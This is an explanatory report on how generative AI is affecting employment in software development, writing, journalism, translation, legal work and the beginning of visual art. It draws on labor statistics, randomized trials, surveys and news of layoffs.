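The bureau has lowered its growth projection for developers. It previously projected 16 percent growth, to 1,961,400 jobs in 2034, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*. It now projects 10 percent growth, with about 69,000 fewer jobs in 2035 than it had projected for 2034. That forecast would be wrong if agents took over design and maintenance as well as coding.

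### AI or the end of the hiring boom?

Technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, when borrowing was cheap and demand for online services was high, and then stopped. The timing of the first job losses fits this explanation better than AI. The share of US jobs that were open, across all industries, peaked at 7.5 percent in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out (Irwin 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*). By January 2024, the US employed fewer software developers than six years earlier, according to ADP Research, part of the payroll company ADP. At the time, the usual AI tool was still an assistant like the one in the company trials. The 26 percent gain among those who had it is too small to explain why companies were hiring far fewer engineers than in 2022.

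Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, also attributes part of the weak hiring in technology to overstaffing after the pandemic and treats AI as a more recent influence, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

Over-hiring during the boom explains less of what has happened since. When companies started advertising again, the rise in postings went mostly to senior roles, and the payroll gap for young workers in exposed jobs was still widening in June 2026. If over-hiring were the whole problem, beginners should have begun to recover along with everyone else. The pattern fits an account in which AI does the small, well-specified tasks that companies used to give beginners, such as fixing a minor bug or writing tests, while experienced developers direct the agents and check the results.

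A weak market could produce some of the same pattern, because an employer who can hire experienced engineers laid off elsewhere has little reason to train a graduate. The two causes are hard to separate in South Korea, where large companies used to recruit new software engineers in annual groups and the leading technology firms have stopped doing so. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), a study of how AI affects the training of junior engineers, reports that postings in the country's information technology sector fell by 43 percent between 2023 and 2024, and that only 4.4 percent of them were for entry-level jobs. It cautions that a causal link between AI and the decline is difficult to establish.

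The end of the boom probably caused most of the fall in software hiring up to early 2024. AI has probably caused much of the continuing decline in beginners' jobs since then, though nobody has measured its share. There is no good evidence so far that AI has reduced the number of jobs for experienced developers, even though their occupation is among the most exposed and agents can now do whole days of their work.

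## What has happened in writing, editing, journalism and translation?

Writing scores about as high as software on most exposure measures. Most writers are self-employed and don't appear in payroll records, so much of the evidence comes from small surveys. AI has probably taken over a good deal of routine commercial copy and everyday translation, mostly from freelancers. Newsrooms have cut staff mainly because revenue has fallen, and AI summaries in search results may be reducing it further. Novelists report lost income, partly from the other work that supports their books.

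### Who pays for writing, and what they are buying

| Kind of writing | Who usually pays | What the buyer wants | What AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial copy | Companies and marketing agencies | Text that sells a product, usually unsigned | Writes the whole text |
| Technical writing | Makers of software, machinery and other complex products | Instructions that are correct for this product | Drafts and updates pages |
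| Journalism | Advertisers and subscribers | New facts that readers can rely on | Summarizes and rewrites stories |
| Books | Readers, through publishers | A story or argument, often by an author they know | Writes passages and imitates styles |
| Translation | Companies, hospitals, courts and publishers | The same meaning in another language | Produces a first version for a translator to correct |

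A fluent AI draft is much more useful to a shop owner who needs a product description than to a newspaper editor who needs a news story. The shop owner can judge the description by reading it, but the editor also has to check whether the facts are true, which takes most of the work.

### Experiments on speed and quality

The best-known early experiment is Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They gave 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and consultants, short writing assignments typical of their jobs, such as press releases and delicate emails. The randomly chosen half who could use ChatGPT took 40 percent less time, and graders scored their work 18 percent higher. The weakest writers gained most, and people using ChatGPT spent less of their time on rough drafts and more on ideas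 and editing.

A 40 percent cut in time means about 67 percent more output per hour, well above the 15 to 30 percent gains in most workplace experiments. Much of the difference comes from the assignments, which took about half an hour each and needed no knowledge of a particular company or client. Nobody had to check facts with a source.

Better models have since increased the gains. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), 300 professional translators worked with models trained with different amounts of computing power. For every tenfold increase in that power, they finished about 12 percent faster and received better grades. Less skilled translators sped up the most.

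Later experiments compare AI writing directly with professionals' writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 people trained in master's programs in creative writing and 516 college-educated members of the public judged pairs of excerpts without knowing which was AI's. When the models worked only from instructions and examples in a prompt, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writers. Their odds of choosing the human excerpt were about six times as high for style and eight times as high for quality. The general readers had no clear preference on style but favored the AI on quality, choosing its excerpts in 50 to 62 percent of trials, depending on the model.

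The researchers then fine-tuned models on the authors' own books, meaning they trained the models further on that text, and readers came to prefer the AI's work. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers. In interviews afterwards, many of the writers who learned that they had preferred AI's text came to define the value of writing by process and intention instead of the quality of the result.

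These tests are limited evidence about the market for books. They used short excerpts, and a novel has to hold together for hundreds of pages. The general readers also barely agreed with each other. Their agreement score was about 0.1, where 0 is chance, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 for the trained readers. Their slight average preference for the AI's writing therefore doesn't mean that most of them would buy its book. The tests do weaken the claim that AI can't write well enough to compete with professionals.

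### Commercial copy and technical manuals

The clearest losses in commercial copy are on freelance platforms, where clients posted about 30 percent fewer writing jobs after ChatGPT's release, relative to more manual work. Copy suits AI because the texts are short, numerous and quick to check. Suppose an online shop has 2,000 products and a copywriter needs 15 minutes to describe each, or 500 hours in all. If AI writes the descriptions and an editor spends three minutes checking each one, the job takes 100 hours. Once every product has a description, the shop has little reason to buy more, so the lower price may bring few extra orders for copy. The shop might spend some of the savings on emails or versions for different customers, but AI can write those too.

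Technical writers are better placed. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Writers* profile, they study product samples, talk with designers and developers, and collect feedback from users. A model can't describe a feature correctly without information about how the feature works, and a wrong instruction can injure a customer. Most technical writers are also employees, so a company that uses AI to draft its manuals still has someone on staff to question the engineers. The bureau expects AI to slow employment growth by making each writer more productive, but it doesn't expect employment to fall.

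### Official job counts and projections

The bureau projects little change in employment for most writing occupations between 2025 and 2035, compared with 3.5 percent growth in total employment. The figures for editors and reporters come from WageDex's *Editor Job Outlook*, which republishes the bureau's data.

| Occupation | Jobs, 2025 | Projected change, 2025–35 | Median pay, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
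| Writers and authors | 140,300 | −0.3% | $76,910 |
| Editors | 105,000 | −1.1% | $77,920 |
| Technical writers | 46,400 | +0.8% | $90,390 |
| News analysts, reporters and journalists | 49,300 (2024) | −5.9% | $62,200 |
| Interpreters and translators | 73,900 | +2% | $60,170 |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics now expects a loss of 500 jobs for writers by 2035 and gives AI as a reason for weaker demand. A year earlier, it projected 4 percent growth, from 135,400 jobs in 2024 to 140,300 in 2034, according to O*NET's *New York Employment Trends*. In its *Employment Projections* (2026) release, the bureau also expects generative AI to limit demand for some jobs in the arts and media.

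These forecasts are deliberately cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the bureau assumes that technology will keep improving at about its historical pace, and it adjusts for AI only where there is convincing evidence of a lasting change. It calls the uncertainty "very high." If AI improves faster than past technology did, as it has recently, the projections will be too optimistic about jobs in the most exposed kinds of writing.

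The yearly job counts are too erratic to show what has already happened. The bureau counted 150,700 writers and authors in 2023, according to *Careers in Reading*, its careers leaflet for schools. The total fell by 10 percent in 2024 and rose by 4 percent in 2025. O*NET OnLine gives 56,400 technical writers in 2024, so the 2025 count of 46,400 would mean that nearly one in five jobs disappeared. Changes in how the surveys classify people could account for much of that drop. The bureau projects that the number will now hold steady.

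### Journalism

Reporters have the worst projection of the five occupations, but the previous edition of the bureau's *News Analysts, Reporters, and Journalists* profile gave financial reasons for the decline. Advertising revenue was falling, and news companies were merging and sharing staff. That edition projected a 4 percent decline, so the outlook has since worsened somewhat. Newspapers employed 28 percent of reporters in 2024 and paid the least of the main employers, with a median of $46,640.

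The 2026 layoffs at McClatchy, which owns 30 newspapers in the United States, show how hard it is to separate AI from these older problems. Earlier in the year the company introduced a "Content Scaling Agent," an AI tool that mostly summarizes articles by its staff, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content*. On September 10 it laid off more than 90 unionized workers at 17 publications. That was about 40 percent of the union's members at the company, according to The NewsGuild's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026). The Idaho Statesman lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors. The Fresno Bee lost seven reporters and an editor, almost 40 percent of its newsroom, according to Weaver (2026), in *The Fresno Bee slashes almost 40% of newsroom amid national layoffs*.

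*McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI* (Patton, 2026) reports that management attributed the layoffs to revenue, telling staff that consumer revenue had fallen by 41 percent while local news costs had stayed flat. However, when the Idaho union formally asked for information, the company replied that the layoffs were not due to an inability to pay wages. Both statements can be true if McClatchy could afford the reporters but had decided that their work no longer brought in enough money.

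AI did not take over the jobs that McClatchy cut. Those who left included the city hall reporters in Miami and Tacoma. A tool that summarizes articles can't interview officials, and without the reporters it has fewer articles to summarize. The Miami Herald hired an "AI-Assisted Reporter" in 2025 to oversee AI-produced stories, but an employee told Mills Rodrigo that by July 2026 that person was just reporting on real estate.

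AI may still have made the cuts easier by letting a paper fill its website with fewer people. One analysis that Mills Rodrigo cites found that AI-generated material made up as much as 20 percent of the articles on the Miami Herald and Kansas City Star sites. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter at the Sacramento Bee, told the Columbia Journalism Review that AI is "clearly part of the plan moving forward." It seems most likely that falling revenue caused the layoffs and that AI affected how many people the company thought it needed afterwards.

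Union contracts gave reporters some control over the AI tool but did not protect their jobs. Many NewsGuild contracts require notice, usually of 30 days, before a company brings in new technology, and several of the McClatchy unions filed grievances because they had received none. Reporters also refused to let the company put their names on AI-generated versions of their stories, and many newsrooms agreed. The union's president, Jon Schleuss, argues that AI text is unpopular and that publishers should instead "focus on humans that are telling stories and holding power to account" (Tameez, 2026, *How the U.S.’s biggest news union is fighting an AI onslaught*). McClatchy's management also said it would invest in journalism that is difficult to replicate, but many of the people it laid off did local accountability reporting, which is that kind of journalism.

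### How AI search summaries reduce publishers' readership

AI can also reduce the work available to writers without doing any of their tasks. Google now often puts an AI-generated summary, called an AI Overview, above its search results. Someone who wants to know how long to boil an egg can read the answer there without visiting the cooking site it came from. The site then sells less advertising and has less money to pay writers.

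Suppose a site gets a million visits a month, half of them from Google, and earns $20 per thousand visits. If clicks from Google fall by 40 percent, the site loses 200,000 visits and $4,000 of its $20,000 monthly income. The owner may have to let a writer go, even though AI has written nothing for the site. Exposure scores don't include this kind of loss because they rate only a worker's own tasks.

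The 40 percent in the example comes from research by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen. According to Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, they found that AI Overviews cut clicks to publishers by about that much without measurably improving people's opinion of the search. Radsch campaigns for publishers' interests, but a second team of five researchers reached a similar conclusion in an August 2026 experiment, which Lazuk (2026) describes in *Examining New Research*. According to their paper's title, AI in search reduces referrals to publishers without improving users' experience.

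Other estimates vary widely. The publisher Ziff Davis said that its unpaid referrals from Google had fallen by about 37 percent (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). This is the company's own account, and its traffic could also have fallen because Google ranked its pages lower or because readers had moved to chatbots. Researchers at the University of Washington estimated that AI Overviews cut search referrals to Wikipedia by only about 5 percent (Southern, 2026, *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*). Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure. Wikipedia is also a poor guide to writers' pay, because volunteers write it and it carries no advertising.

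There is some evidence in Google's favor. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) reports that a website opted out of Google's AI features and estimated that they had supplied 21 percent of its clicks. This does not contradict Agarwal and Sen. After the site opted out, its competitors still appeared in the summaries, so the test shows that a site is better off inside them than outside. It can't show how many clicks the site would get if Google had no summaries.

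US courts have so far given publishers no remedy. In September 2025 the judge in the government's monopoly case against Google declined to require the company to let publishers keep their content out of its AI products, noting that no publisher had testified. The new experiments came too late for that case, but competition authorities in Europe, Britain, Brazil and India are examining Google's AI search.

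Nobody has yet measured how many writing jobs have disappeared because of the lost clicks. The effect is likely to be largest at sites that answer simple factual questions and depend on advertising, and smaller at publications whose subscribers come to them directly.

### Translation

Translation has the longest record, because free machine translation was in wide use more than a decade before ChatGPT. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labor markets in the United States after 2010, when Google Translate came out as an app. Translator employment grew more slowly where people used the app more. This could also be because people in places with few translators rely more on the app, so the researchers used an instrumental variable, a source of differences in app use that should be unrelated to local demand for translators, and the result held. They estimate that without the app, the country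 would have added about 28,000 more translator jobs by 2023, more than a third of the occupation's present size.

The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* describes the same timing. Growth in the number of interpreters and translators slowed to almost nothing around 2010, and their pay began to fall relative to the average worker's. Newer AI tools seem to have reduced the number of translators outright, according to the newspaper. Early machine translation was often poor, so a tool can reduce demand for professionals without matching their quality. Many clients only need to understand a document and will accept a clumsy free translation.

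The bureau's forecast of 2 percent growth hides much of this because it counts interpreters and translators together. The reasons for growth in its *Interpreters and Translators* profile mostly concern interpreting, such as video calls with sign language interpreters. The profile says AI makes translators' work more efficient but computers can't yet match human translators in most cases. Even if that is true, it would protect translators only where clients are willing to pay for higher quality.

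Some of the remaining translation work is now post-editing, in which software produces a translation and the translator corrects it, usually for a lower rate per word. As a hypothetical example, a translator who charges 12 cents a word and translates 2,500 words a day earns $300. At 5 cents a word for post-editing, the same translator must correct 6,000 words a day to earn as much. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025), a review, reports that translators generally dislike post-editing and that platforms impose poorly paid post-editing on them. It also describes a splitting market, in which low-value work is under threat while clients at the top still need very good translators and the number of technology-related language jobs is growing.

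### Surveys of authors and translators

The most quoted survey was run in January 2024 by the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators. The European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reports that 36 percent of translators and 26 percent of illustrators had already lost work to generative AI. Eight percent of translators had used AI because publishers or other clients asked them to. Publishers Weekly reports that 43 percent of literary translators in the survey had seen their earnings fall because of AI.

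The survey went to the society's 12,500 members and to other authors, and 787 people replied, a response rate of at most 6 percent. The figures show that AI had cost a substantial number of translators work by early 2024, but the true share could be well below 36 percent because people who had lost work had more reason to answer. Later publications have made the result look newer and larger than it is. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) dates it to 2026 and describes all 787 respondents as members of an organization for translators, though many were writers and illustrators.

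For novelists, the main source is a 2025 study by Clementine Collett at the University of Cambridge, who surveyed 258 published novelists and 74 people in the book trade, such as editors and agents. The university's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that 39 percent of the novelists say generative AI has already reduced their income, 85 percent expect it to do so in future, and 51 percent think it is likely to replace their work entirely. If the 258 were a random sample of British novelists, the 39 percent would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way, but worried novelists were probably more likely to take part.

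Some of the lost income behind the 39 percent figure came from other work that supports novel writing, not from book sales. A novelist who writes marketing copy three days a week can lose that job to AI and may then have to give up writing novels, even though her books sell as well as before.

### Do reputations protect authors?

Buyers' tastes should protect well-known authors much more than writers of unsigned copy. A reader who buys a favorite novelist's new book wants that writer's work, not a good imitation.

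The blind tests hid the author's name, so they measured only the quality of the text, and they showed that a fine-tuned model can beat a trained writer. Quality is therefore weak protection for an author, who is left with the value of a name, including readers' interest in the person behind the book. Many of the writers in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* made a similar argument when they learned that they had preferred the model's writing. The argument may well be right about famous authors, but none of these experiments tested whether readers would pay more for a human's name.

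Unknown writers have no reputation to rely on, and readers who want any good romance or thriller may not mind who wrote it. Collett's respondents saw writers of genre fiction as the most exposed for this reason. If most novelists support themselves with such books, magazine work and copywriting until they are known, AI could reduce the number of future well-known authors without harming present ones. That would take years to show up in sales figures, and it wouldn't show up in a survey of published novelists, which leaves out people who gave up before publishing.

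## What has happened in legal work?

Early exposure studies put law near the top of their rankings, but the number of lawyers in the United States has held up so far, and revenue at the largest firms is growing quickly. The signs of lost work appear among paralegals, support staff and, less clearly, junior lawyers. Most of that evidence comes from vacancy counts and trade news, which rarely show whether AI was the cause.

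### Why early studies ranked law so high

The best-known estimate comes from *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, a Goldman Sachs report published in March 2023. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues estimated that AI could automate 44 percent of the work in US legal occupations, second only to office and administrative support at 46 percent. The fields that lead most other rankings were far lower, with computer and mathematical occupations at 29 percent and arts, design and media at 26 percent.

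The bank's economists judged 13 of 39 general work activities in O*NET to be exposed, including getting, processing and documenting information. O*NET also rates how demanding each activity is in each occupation, from 1 to 7, and they assumed that AI could manage anything up to level 4. Checking a complicated insurance claim against a policy is level 4, while ruling on a complicated motion in court is level 6. The economists then averaged over each occupation's essential tasks, giving more weight to important and complex ones.

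A legal technology blog post, 3 Geeks' *44% of Investment Bankers Think They Can Make Lots of Money* (2023), tried to reproduce Goldman's 44 percent figure for lawyers. O*NET rates ten of the 13 activities above level 4 when lawyers do them, so AI would cover only three of the 39, or 8 percent. Counting everything below level 5 gives seven of 39, or 18 percent. Even if AI could do all 13, a simple count would give 33 percent. Goldman's figure therefore depends heavily on the weights and on which tasks count as essential, and Goldman did not publish its formula. The O*NET ratings for lawyers come from only 31 people.

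These objections make the number unreliable, but they don't show that the true share is low. The level 4 limit was a guess about 2023 technology. None of the 13 activities rates above 6 for lawyers, so a system that could work at level 6 would cover them all.

Goldman published a new estimate in 2025. Artificial Lawyer's *Updated, Around 17% of Legal Jobs At AI Risk* (2025) used a Goldman chart to calculate that about 228,000 legal jobs were at risk, then divided by 1,322,000 American lawyers to get 17 percent. The 228,000 probably covers the whole legal sector, including paralegals and other staff, while the 1,322,000 counts only lawyers. The 17 percent is also a share of jobs, while the earlier 44 percent was a share of tasks, so comparing them doesn't show that the risk fell.

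*How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) ranked legal services first among industries for exposure to language modeling. Law teachers, arbitrators and judges were among the 20 most exposed occupations, but lawyers were not. An industry's score is an average across its workers, and almost everyone at a law firm does office work. A hospital's average also includes cleaners and cooks. Legal services therefore rank first partly because law firms have so few manual jobs.

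### Who does which part of the work

Later measures disagree about law partly because they weight its tasks differently, and different people do those tasks. Junior associates are salaried lawyers in their first years at a firm. Partners own the firm, bring in clients and earn part of their income from the hours that associates bill.

| Work | Who does most of it | What AI can do | What is left for a person |
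|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Junior associates, paralegals | Find and summarize rulings | Check that each ruling exists and still applies |
| Document review | Paralegals, junior associates | Sort files and flag passages | Decide the doubtful ones |
| Drafting | Junior associates | Write first versions of complaints, contracts and memos | Fit the text to the client's facts and strategy |
| Advice | Partners, senior associates | List options and risks | Judge what the client wants and take responsibility |
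| Negotiation | Partners, senior associates | Suggest changes to a contract | Bargain with the other side |
| Court appearance | Licensed lawyers | Prepare outlines and questions | Speak for the client |

AI is strongest on the first three rows, which fill much of a paralegal's or junior associate's week and little of a partner's.

### Trials with law students

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ran the first randomized trial of a language model's effect on legal analysis. In the summer of 2023, they gave 60 students at the University of Minnesota four assignments typical of a junior lawyer's work and randomly decided who could use GPT-4 on each. Students with GPT-4 took 32 percent less time to draft a contract, 24 percent less for a complaint, 21 percent less for part of an employee handbook and 12 percent less for a client memo. The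 quality of their work changed little. The largest gain was 0.24 points on a four-point scale, less than the difference between a B and a B plus, and the memos got slightly worse.

Two years later, newer tools improved the quality of the work as well as its speed. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) gave 127 students six assignments. They tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, a legal product that looks up real sources and bases its answers on them. According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025), each system improved quality on four assignments and saved time on five. Neither improved the only transactional assignment, a non-disclosure agreement, and the evidence on accuracy was mixed. Schwarcz and colleagues put the productivity gains at 50 to 130 percent. Those figures evidently reflect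 better work as well as faster work, because even the largest time saving, 37 percent, would raise output per hour by only 59 percent.

Other trials tested AI as a reading aid. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues had 206 students work with legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

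A Los Angeles court handles up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, which it can grant when the person being sued does not respond. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built the court a tool that checks each file against the legal requirements and shows the passages behind its recommendation. In a trial with 66 law students, those who had the tool were 26 percent faster and 6 percent more accurate. The gains were largest for requirements that take a lot of searching through documents.

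In a trial with about 100 students, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, those who used AI to pull together legal sources did that part 50 to 70 percent better. They also did better on the next step, which everyone completed without AI. All the students then revised their memos with AI. Weak drafts tended to improve, but some strong ones got worse.

| Trial | Students | Tool | Time | Quality |
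|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 60 | GPT-4 | 12–32% less | Little change |
| Schwarcz and colleagues | 127 | o1-preview | 12–28% less on five of six tasks | 10–28% better on four of six |
| Schwarcz and colleagues | 127 | Vincent AI | 14–37% less on five of six tasks | 8–15% better on four of six |
| Nielsen and colleagues | 206 | AI highlighting | 30% less | No measured loss |
| Worledge and colleagues | 66 | Default judgment tool | 26% less | 6% more accurate |

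All the participants were students, so the trials are a better guide to junior associates than to partners. In the GPT-4 trial, the weakest students gained most in quality, and the Minnesota result suggests that skilled lawyers could lose by relying on AI's revisions. The time savings are smaller than the 50 percent threshold used in exposure ratings. A junior associate who spends half of a 40-hour week on such assignments and saves a quarter of that time would save five hours. Current tools are much stronger than those in the first two trials and probably save more time.

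### Whole cases are harder than single tasks

One serious mistake can spoil a contract or a lawsuit, so it matters whether AI gets every part of a legal task right. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) compares legal benchmarks that give credit for each correct part with benchmarks that count a task only if every part is right. The best score on LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, rose from about 64 percent in early 2023 to 89 percent in October 2026. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, which requires every part to be right, the best model passed about 25 percent of tasks that month.

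Small error rates add up over a long task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met about 83 percent of the requirements on the Legal Agent Benchmark. If a task had ten requirements and the model had an independent 83 percent chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten about 16 percent of the time (0.83^10). But the pass rate more than tripled in five months, from about 7 percent in May 2026.

Zhang and colleagues work for micro1, which makes legal benchmarks, including one on which no model has completed a whole case. The Legal Agent Benchmark, from a different company, Harvey, supports the same conclusion.

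### Invented citations, liability and confidentiality

Language models sometimes cite court rulings that do not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited fictitious rulings from ChatGPT. Courts have since penalized lawyers in many similar cases. In 2025 a court-appointed official in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 over a brief with false citations.

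Tools that look up real sources make fewer such mistakes. In the 2025 trial, work done with Vincent AI contained three invented items and work done with o1-preview contained 11. But looking up sources doesn't prevent other errors. For *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced public defenders put 100 questions to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies. They found problems in 66 percent of the answers, counting missed legal nuances and incomplete answers as well as inventions.

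People make mistakes too. Worledge and colleagues checked 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment without the tool. In 4 percent, a major defect should have blocked the judgment, and in 10 percent the amount should have been lower. The court's attorneys had about four minutes per case. When courts and firms already do a task in a hurry, the fair comparison is between AI and people working under that time pressure.

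Lawyers remain responsible for whatever they file. The State Bar of California tells them to "critically review, validate, and correct" what AI produces. Having to read every cited ruling preserves some hours of work, mostly for people qualified to check the output.

Confidentiality is another obstacle. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* warns that details sent to a commercial AI service may lose attorney-client privilege, which protects what clients tell their lawyers, and a court could then order the details disclosed. A firm can reduce the risk with a private system, but setting one up takes money and time.

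### Licensing and people who represent themselves

In most of the United States, only a licensed lawyer may represent someone else in court or give legal advice for pay. An AI company therefore can't simply sell itself as a law firm. But people may represent themselves in most cases, and a chatbot can help them write their court papers.

More people now represent themselves in federal civil cases. Zhang and colleagues found that between 2005 and 2022, the share of these cases with a self-represented party, excluding prisoners' petitions, stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 percent. It reached 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. They estimated that the share rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier trend. Prisoners are an imperfect comparison because about 90 percent of their petitions already involved no lawyer, which left little room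 for an increase. The result also holds when measured as a change in odds, which partly addresses this problem.

The share of people who sued without a lawyer rose most in types of case where the person suing has to write a long complaint. Between the 2010–2022 average and 2025, it rose from 26 to 38 percent in civil rights cases but only from 2.9 to 3.4 percent in intellectual property cases. AI explains this pattern better than a general rise in lawsuits would.

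So far, this seems to have added cases more than it has taken clients from lawyers. Cases in which every party had a lawyer grew by 21 percent between 2022 and 2025, though they were 3 percent below their 2019 level. After inflation, household spending on legal services in 2025 was 12 percent above its pre-pandemic trend. Many of the new litigants probably could not have afforded a lawyer. Their suits may even create work for lawyers, because the people and companies they sue often hire one.

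### Hourly billing

Most large firms charge by the hour, so faster work can reduce their income. An associate who bills $600 an hour and spends ten hours on a contract brings in $6,000. If AI cuts the time to seven hours, the bill falls to $4,200. The firm can avoid the loss by finding three more hours of work, charging a fixed fee or raising the rate to $857.

Clients can also forbid AI. Zhang and colleagues model a client who weighs the benefit of AI against a risk that grows with the value of the case. If the client expects AI to save $5,000 and expects errors and leaks to cost 0.1 percent of the case's value, AI is worth allowing only in cases worth less than $5 million. Under this model, the firms with the most valuable cases have the least to gain from AI. Data on 41 large firms loosely fit this prediction, since associates reported the strongest use of AI at firms with lower revenue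 per lawyer. Nobody has tested whether the highest-paying clients are the ones that forbid AI.

The largest law firms have not suffered yet. Revenue at the 100 highest-earning US firms rose by 13 percent in 2025. In a sample of 50 of them, billable hours rose by only 0.1 percent, while their rates rose by about 9 percent. Midsize firms, which charge less, billed about 5 percent more hours in the second half of the year.

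Clients moving routine work to cheaper firms could produce part of this pattern. Suppose a firm bills 100 hours of routine work at $700 and 100 hours of major lawsuits at $1,300, an average of $1,000. If half of the routine work goes elsewhere, the average rises to $1,100, even though the firm has raised no prices and lost a quarter of its hours. Clients were already moving work this way before generative AI, so the 2025 figures don't show how much AI contributed.

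### Lawyers' jobs

Census survey data show no fall in the number of lawyers through 2024. Zhang and colleagues found that law firms employed 4.1 percent more salaried lawyers in 2024 than their 2010–2019 trend predicted. The gap was 8.7 percent in 2021, which implies that the number of these lawyers barely changed between those years. The hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 makes this period hard to judge, because firms that had just hired heavily had less need to grow. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbots on the pay or hours of legal professionals in 2023 and 2024.

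Companies don't seem to have used AI on any scale to do legal work themselves instead of hiring outside firms. The share of salaried private-sector lawyers who work outside law firms rose from 22.8 percent in 2010 to 28.7 percent in 2019, and was 29.0 percent in 2024. Industries that adopted AI faster did not hire more lawyers of their own.

Demand for outside lawyers also held up after 2024. Large firms' hours in litigation and in labor and employment law were still growing strongly in the third quarter of 2026. Hours in patent and tax work, on which AI scores relatively well, had fallen since 2019, but most of that decline came before ChatGPT was released.

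The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of lawyers would grow about 4 percent from 2024 to 2034, while the number of paralegals would barely change. Like the bureau's projections for writers, both could be too high if AI keeps improving faster than past technologies did.

### Paralegals, junior lawyers and support staff

The largest reported fall is in paralegal recruitment. Paralegal vacancies have dropped by more than 60 percent since 2023, according to The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026), while the number of qualified solicitors, as most British lawyers are called, has kept growing. Exposure scores would predict this pattern if AI did paralegals' document work and lawyers checked it. But vacancies fall by a much larger percentage than jobs do. If a firm has 100 paralegals and 20 leave each year, it normally advertises 20 jobs. If it advertises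 only eight, vacancies drop by 60 percent but the staff shrinks by 12 percent. Vacancies for many kinds of office work have also fallen since 2023, and the report does not separate the effect of AI from that general decline.

Evidence about junior lawyers is thinner. LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026) reports a shift in recruitment at large firms, citing Cooley, which was filling 14 technology posts for its new AI business, a small number for a large firm. Krajelis (2026), in *The rise of the legal engineer*, describes a new career for lawyers in this kind of work. Other firms are retraining their juniors. Ropes & Gray is giving its juniors 400 hours to learn AI, according to LawFuel's *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI* (2026). That is about a fifth of the hours that large firms typically expect an associate to bill in a year, so the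 firm is spending a good deal to keep them useful.

Graduate hiring figures are slow to show any effect of AI. Just over 93 percent of the US law class of 2024 had jobs ten months after graduating, a record at the time, according to the National Association for Law Placement. But large firms choose most new associates through summer programs about two years ahead, so many of these graduates got their places before ChatGPT existed. Cuts that firms made in 2026 would appear mainly in the figures for the classes of 2027 and 2028.

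The clearest job cuts have been among support staff. K&L Gates announced in July 2026 that it would cut about 10 percent of its business staff, following cuts at Clifford Chance, Baker McKenzie and BCLP (Winter, 2026, *K&L Gates to axe 10% of support staff*). K&L Gates's managing partner attributed the decision to a review of the firm's structure and did not mention AI in the announcement. Clifford Chance had named greater use of AI among its reasons for cutting London support jobs in late 2025. About 1,000 staff at another large firm, Weil, Gotshal & Manges, are looking for work, and recruiters expect them to have more trouble finding it than the firm's lawyers, according to Law360's *Weil's 1,000 Staff Face 'Absorption' Issue In Hunt For Roles*.

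Exposure scores for legal occupations don't cover most of these people, who work in areas such as marketing, finance and human resources. O*NET lists even legal secretaries under office and administrative support, the only group Goldman scored above law. A study of only lawyers and paralegals would miss these cuts.

Qualified lawyers are therefore highly exposed to AI, but so far there is no visible job loss among them. AI has probably begun to reduce the hiring of paralegals and support staff, although no study has separated its effect from ordinary cost-cutting. The trials give firms a reason to hire fewer junior associates, but there is no reliable count yet of how many firms have done so.

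## What has happened in illustration, design and visual art?

Surveys in Britain and Japan suggest that image generators have cost many illustrators some work. Studies of online image markets found that people posted or sold fewer pictures after AI images arrived. US employment data show much less damage, with about 2 percent fewer graphic designers in 2024 than in 2022. Freelancers who make inexpensive commercial pictures are probably losing the most, because their buyers often don't mind how a picture was made.

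### Who buys images

| Work | Usual buyer | Does it matter who made it? | Main use of image generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock imagery | Businesses, bloggers, journalists | Rarely, if the rights are clear | The finished picture |
| Graphic design | Companies | Rarely, if the design fits the brand | Backgrounds, edits, early ideas |
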